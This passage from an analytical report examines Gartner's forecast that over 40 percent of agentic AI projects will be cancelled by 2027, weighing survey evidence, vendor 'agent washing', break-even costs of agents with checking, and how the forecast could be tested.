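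In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers responded to the attention their paper drew. They stand by the results, citing degradation of 19 to 34 percent for strong models and less than 1 percent for Python. But they describe the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of overall capability, task success or what users experience, and reject the conclusion that AI systems have no practical value at work. They add that commercial products can limit the damage with specialised tools and repeated checks. They offer no measurements of this, and Microsoft sells such products, but the point is reasonable. A simple program that compares a ledger's total before and after each edit would catch many wrong or missing amounts.

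## Will 40 percent of agent projects be cancelled?

On 25 June 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. "Agentic AI" is the industry's usual term for AI agents and the systems around them.

Anushree Verma, a Gartner analyst, said that most of these projects were early experiments or proofs of concept, "mostly driven by hype" and often misapplied. That makes a 40 percent cancellation rate less dramatic than it sounds, because companies run proofs of concept to find out whether an idea works, and stopping one that doesn't is usually cheap. Verma also said that the models of the time could not achieve complex business goals on their own or follow nuanced instructions over time. The Carnegie Mellon and Salesforce results are directly relevant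 to this claim, but it is probably the most outdated part of her argument, since agents have improved a lot.

In the same release, Gartner forecast that by 2028 agents would make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions, up from none in 2024, and that 33 percent of enterprise software applications would include them, up from less than 1 percent. Both forecasts could come true even if many projects are cancelled. If a supplier adds an agent to its accounting software, for example, every customer gets one without starting a project.

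In August, Gartner (2025) forecast that up to 40 percent of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by 2026. That is a higher share than in the June forecast, and two years sooner, though the two forecasts may define agents differently. This 40 percent is easy to confuse with the forecast share of cancelled projects, but "up to 40 percent" is a much safer prediction because any smaller share would fit it.

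### Agent washing

Gartner accused many vendors of "agent washing", which means selling existing products that have no substantial ability to act on their own as agents. These products include AI assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed series of steps).

Gartner estimates that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors are real. Even if "thousands" means just 2,000, that is 6.5 percent. The estimate is hard to check because Gartner did not name the 130 in its release or explain how it judged them.

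Gartner (2025) surveyed 413 marketing technology leaders between June and August 2025. Of those with agents in pilots or production, 45 percent thought vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Agent washing may account for some of this dissatisfaction, but half of the leaders said their own organisations lacked the technical infrastructure for agents.

Agent washing could raise the cancellation rate even if real agents worked well, since a customer who paid for an agent and got a chatbot has good reason to cancel. It also makes it harder to tell which projects to count as agent projects. When Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June, 75 percent were piloting, deploying or had deployed "some form of AI agents". Only 15 percent were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight.

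### Where the 40 percent comes from

Gartner did not explain in the release how it arrived at 40 percent. The only survey it cited there was a January 2025 poll of 3,412 people who attended a webinar. Of these, 19 percent said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42 percent conservatively and 8 percent not at all. The other 31 percent were waiting or unsure. The poll did not ask about cancellation, and people who attend a Gartner webinar are probably not typical of all companies anyway. The forecast is presumably based on the analysts' judgement and their conversations with clients. Gartner's report for paying clients may give more detail.

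Gartner earns money from both sides of this market. It offers technology buyers research, private consultations with analysts, help negotiating with vendors, and conferences. It offers vendors exhibition space at those conferences and guidance on competing in the AI market. The June release contains both a warning about hype, which gives buyers a reason to pay for advice, and a forecast of rapid growth, which gives vendors one. The 40 percent figure could still be right, but without a published method, outsiders have to take it on trust.

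### Why a failure rate does not give a cancellation rate

Whether an agent pays for itself depends on more than its failure rate. The best agent in the Carnegie Mellon study cost $4.20 per attempt and succeeded 30.3 percent of the time, which works out to about $13.90 per finished task. That figure excludes the cost of checking. Someone has to check every attempt, including the failures, and will miss some errors.

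An agent breaks even when a finished task is worth:

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it + expected harm) ÷ success rate

The expected harm per attempt is the failure rate, times the share of failures the checker misses, times the damage each missed failure does. Suppose, for illustration, that a checker who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each attempt and misses one failure in 20, and that each missed failure costs the company $200. With figures like these, the break-even value can rise quickly.

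| Situation | Success rate | Agent | Checking | Expected harm | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | $4.20 | – | – | $13.90 |
| With checking | 30.3% | $4.20 | $10.00 | – | $46.90 |
| With checking and missed errors | 30.3% | $4.20 | $10.00 | $6.97 | $69.90 |
| The same with a better agent | 60% | $4.20 | $10.00 | $4.00 | $30.30 |

Freelancers hired by Wang and colleagues for similar tasks charged an average of $24.79. At that price, the agent with a 30.3 percent success rate is worth using only if checking costs less than about $3.30 per attempt, or roughly three minutes of the checker's time. This assumes the checker catches every error.

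Two companies could therefore use the same agent, with the same failure rate, and sensibly make opposite decisions. With the costs in the third row, a company that values the task at $100 gains about $9 per attempt, while one that values it at $30 loses about $12. Gartner also warns that connecting agents to older systems often requires costly modifications. If these cost $50,000, the first company would need about 5,500 attempts to earn the money back.

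The $4.20 is also an average. An agent that gets stuck and keeps trying uses the model more, so a company can't know the cost of a task in advance. In *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (Gibson, 2026), the Gartner analyst Alicia Mullery makes the same point about AI in general, contrasting it with traditional technology, whose costs are largely predictable.

A company can also avoid a high failure rate by giving the agent only work it does well, and one purpose of a pilot is to identify that work.

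### What surveys have found since

Companies have adopted agents quickly since the forecast. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17 percent of organisations had deployed them in the middle of 2025, when Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,501 chief information officers and other technology executives. A year later, Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026) put the share at 37 percent, with another 34 percent planning to deploy agents within 12 months. Funding for agents was also set to rise by an average of 31.8 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for IT budgets overall.

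This growth doesn't refute the forecast, because the surveys count organisations, not projects. A company that started five agent projects and cancelled four would still count as having deployed agents.

Most of the gloomier findings are about AI in general, not agents. Gibson reports that only 13 percent of the 2,002 technology executives in Gartner's 2026 survey had seen significant or transformational value from AI, and that Gartner gives any one use of AI a one-in-five chance of success. Even if agent projects do no better, 40 percent may not be too low an estimate for cancellations, because companies don't cancel everything that fails. Only 31 percent of the executives had guidelines for when a pilot should not go into production, and 17 percent had them for abandoning low-value AI already in use.

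The organisations with such guidelines were more than twice as likely to be among the best performers in the survey. This suggests that a high cancellation rate could partly reflect good management, though it doesn't prove that the guidelines caused the better results. Gartner now advises companies to eliminate "zombie AI" projects, which use resources without delivering value, and to end any AI investment that shows no value within 90 days. If enough clients follow this advice, it will help make Gartner's forecast come true.

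Another Gartner survey, of 1,303 respondents in early 2026, is weaker evidence for cancelling projects. Gartner (2026) found that only 22 percent of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. "High performers" reported positive returns from 81 percent of their AI initiatives. But Gartner describes high performers as organisations that, among other things, regularly review projects and end the weak ones or move money away from them. If the count leaves out discontinued projects, the share with positive returns will rise almost automatically. TechInformed, a technology news site, points out that Gartner's release also does not define a positive return or establish that the management practices caused the returns.

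In the same survey, productivity was a key target for 75 percent of the leaders. Gibson's *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* (2026) reports that Gartner said in October that 97 percent of organisations could not achieve their desired cost savings from AI through productivity alone. The headline of TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) makes a much stronger claim. A company that hoped to save $10 million and saved $8 million would be among the 97 percent, even though it had saved money. TechSpot also cites a survey by the consultancy PwC in which 56 percent of 4,454 chief executives had seen neither lower costs nor higher revenue from AI. This measures disappointment more directly, but it isn't specific to agents either.

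*Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026), an article for the news site TechRadar, reports that more than half of firms have abandoned AI projects over unclear goals. This doesn't confirm the forecast, because it is a share of firms and the forecast is about a share of projects. If 100 firms ran ten projects each and 55 of them abandoned one, only 5.5 percent of the projects would have been abandoned.

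The causes that Gartner named have better support than its 40 percent forecast. On costs, Gibson reports that 38 percent of companies were over budget on AI. On value, 78 percent of 297 heads of human resources told Gartner in July 2026 that their leaders did not agree on where AI creates value. On risk, only 13 percent of the managers in Gartner's mid-2025 software survey strongly agreed that they had the right structures to govern agents. These problems are evidently common, but the figures don't show how often they lead a company to cancel an agent project.

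At a conference on 26 August 2026, an analyst at Gartner Japan repeated the 40 percent forecast and gave the same three causes, according to the Japanese trade site DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026). The analyst also warned that vendors were moving from fixed fees to charges based on use, which could produce unexpectedly high bills. Over the previous 14 months, agents had become much more capable and the share of companies using them had roughly doubled. A new estimate would be unlikely to match the old one exactly, so the analyst was probably repeating the original figure.

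### What would settle the forecast

The deadline is still almost 13 months away. To test the forecast, researchers could take a random sample of companies, list every agent project that was under way on 25 June 2025, and record what had happened to each by 31 December 2027. The forecast would be right if companies had cancelled half of the projects and wrong if they had cancelled 30 percent. A result close to 40 percent would be inconclusive, because even with 1,000 projects the margin of error would be at least three percentage points.

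Whether the forecast comes true could depend on which projects are counted. Suppose companies had 100 projects under way in June 2025 and cancel 50 of them. They start another 300 later and cancel 60 of those before the deadline, partly because the newer projects have had less time to go wrong. The cancellation rate is 50 percent for the original projects but 27.5 percent for all 400. Verma's remark about what most projects were like "right now" suggests that Gartner meant the original projects, but the wording of the forecast allows either reading.

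The researchers would also need to decide in advance whether a relabelled chatbot counts as an agent, and whether a project that a company pauses or merges with another counts as cancelled. They should record why each project was cancelled. If a company drops an agent because a newer one does the job better, the cancellation adds to the total but has little to do with the costs, unclear value and weak controls that Gartner warned about.
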